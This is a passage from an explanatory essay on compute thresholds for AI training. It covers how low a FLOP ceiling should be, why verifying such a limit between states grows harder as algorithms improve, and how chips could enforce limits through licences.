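| Accounting for research compute | How long each known chip worked and, in time, whether it was training | Which work advances capabilities |

### Setting a ceiling

A ceiling on training has no second stage to correct mistakes. If the threshold in the invented example were a ban, it would block 14 harmless models and 6 dangerous ones, and allow the other 4 dangerous models.

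Supporters accept that a compute limit will block harmless models because they think letting a dangerous one through could be far worse. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They would rather limit capability directly, but settle for compute as "an available proxy". For anyone who shares their estimate of the danger, the ceiling has to be low enough to avoid missing a dangerous model, even if it blocks many harmless ones.

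Supporters disagree widely about how low the compute limit should be. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than national laws, but the bans that Koopmanschap and Barten list in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) begin at thresholds from 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues) to 10^27 FLOP (*Keep the Future Human*, 2023). The highest threshold would allow a training run ten times larger than those behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

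Setting the ceiling well below the level where danger begins buys time. If that level is K times the ceiling and methods improve by a factor of r each year, the margin lasts

T = ln K / ln r years

A hundredfold margin lasts 4.2 years if methods improve by 3× a year, and two years if they improve by 10×. Making the margin ten times larger adds 2.1 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster. Nobody knows the actual margin, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes.

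Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP, slightly below what DeepSeek used to train V3, partly to leave such a margin. They would allow exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The limit would then block fewer harmless models, but officials would have to judge which projects are safe.

The draft also limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took several times that, so the limit would have stopped it. But fine-tuning student models on R1's solutions took less than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft's monitoring begins. The limit could therefore prevent someone from making a new teacher by heavy reinforcement learning, but not from training students on the solutions of existing teachers.

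*Keep the Future Human* would treat distillation more strictly than European law does, by counting the teacher's training compute in the student's total. It would also cap the speed at which anyone may run AI at 10^20 FLOP/s, the rated speed of about 100,000 H100s. That would restrict the use of huge numbers of AI workers, but a malicious user who needs eight chips for a day would stay far below the cap.

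### Verifying a limit between states

Countries have set numerical limits on weapons before. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons. A compute limit differs because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same 10^24 FLOP, whereas a 150-kiloton explosion is as destructive now as it was in 1974, whatever the bomb's design.

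A treaty meant to keep a certain capability out of reach therefore has to lower its limit, and each reduction means that smaller groups of machines can reach the limit. Scher and colleagues put the reduction at a factor of three a year. The table starts from a limit of 10^25 FLOP and shows how many H100s could reach each year's limit in 30 days at 40% utilisation. The last column describes how a data centre of about that size looks from outside, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's account.

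| Years from now | Limit for the same capability | H100s needed | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 9,600 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,070 | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 120 | Roughly a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 13 | Probably nothing distinctive |

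At 10× a year, the limit would fall to 10^23 FLOP after only two years.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to hold up fairly well as the limit falls, and finding hidden chips to become intractable first. Inspectors can monitor each known chip individually and, as a last resort, cut the power to a whole building. New chips come from a small number of factories, which makes them easier to track.

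The evidence here is thin, but all of it suggests that smaller limits are harder to verify. One program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts, about the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four below that. A smaller limit also means many more places to check. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, and the number above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, at 10,000 to 30,000.

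Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is also traceable, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is enough for 100 clusters of 10,000 chips or 10,000 clusters of 100. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide chips. If a country is actively concealing them, Koopmanschap and Barten say, outsiders can't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

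Scher and colleagues deal with the falling limit partly by making it easy to change. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it. Either country could therefore block a lasting reduction. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would use them to track how fast methods were improving.

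The draft also bans most research into better training methods, to try to keep the limit from having to fall. The rest of the plan depends on this ban. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, on the grounds that 16 chips would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If methods kept improving by 3× a year, then two years from now, 81 days of training on the same chips could produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP today.

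Inspectors could check part of the research ban by examining the code of the larger approved runs, which would be allowed to use only techniques on an official list. For the rest, Scher and colleagues rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which would make this easier. These methods may well deter most researchers, but they can't prove that nobody has found a better algorithm. Parties that chose a FLOP limit because they could verify it would therefore also depend on a research ban that is much harder to verify.

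*AI 2040 Plan A* would make new algorithms public instead of banning the search for them, and would leave an international consortium to decide which are too dangerous to use. According to a comment in the discussion of the plan, the AI Futures Project expects the treaty to collapse eventually and wants the slowdown mainly so that alignment research can get ahead.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that a collapse would then be more dangerous than if there had been no treaty. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes AI-driven progress about five times as fast, a burst of progress that would otherwise take a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The fivefold figure is very uncertain, but the danger doesn't depend on its exact value. The banned algorithms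 would also be ready for any defector to use. A ban on research would leave fewer unused algorithms if it worked.

Between rival states, a compute limit is most useful while dangerous training still takes thousands of chips in one place. Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 nuclear test ban as a precedent for matching a treaty to what its parties can detect. It left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect.

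### Building the limit into chips

A chip can reliably count operations without an inspector present, but it can count only its own share of a training run. If 10,000 chips split a run of 10^25 FLOP equally, each performs 10^21. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs that many in 29 days, whatever the work, so a simple cap of 10^21 operations per chip would also shut down chips that had spent the month serving customers.

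Designers can make chips detect training, limit how fast chips communicate with one another, or make them depend on licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes licensing among its mechanisms. A licensed chip works only while it holds a valid signed permit, and the licensing body can ask what the chips are for before renewing it. The chip can then prove that it stayed within its permit, but people have to judge whether the job deserved one.

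Licences also allow the limit to be changed after the chips are sold. A permanent limit would go out of date while the chip was still working. Suppose a manufacturer builds in a limit of 10^24 FLOP and the chip stays in use for five years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that took 10^24 FLOP at the start would take only 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP by the end, and the chip would still allow 243 times that much.

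Permits that expire would let the licensing body lower the limit every year, but would also give it power over every owner's chips. A mistaken refusal could stop a hospital's work, so owners would need a quick way to appeal. The licensing body could keep such mistakes rare by using the chip's count to separate small jobs from large ones, granting permits automatically for the small jobs and having people review the large ones.

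That works only while dangerous jobs are large. A single H100 could perform 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP in about four months, so by the fifth year in this example the licensing body would have to review how people used individual chips.
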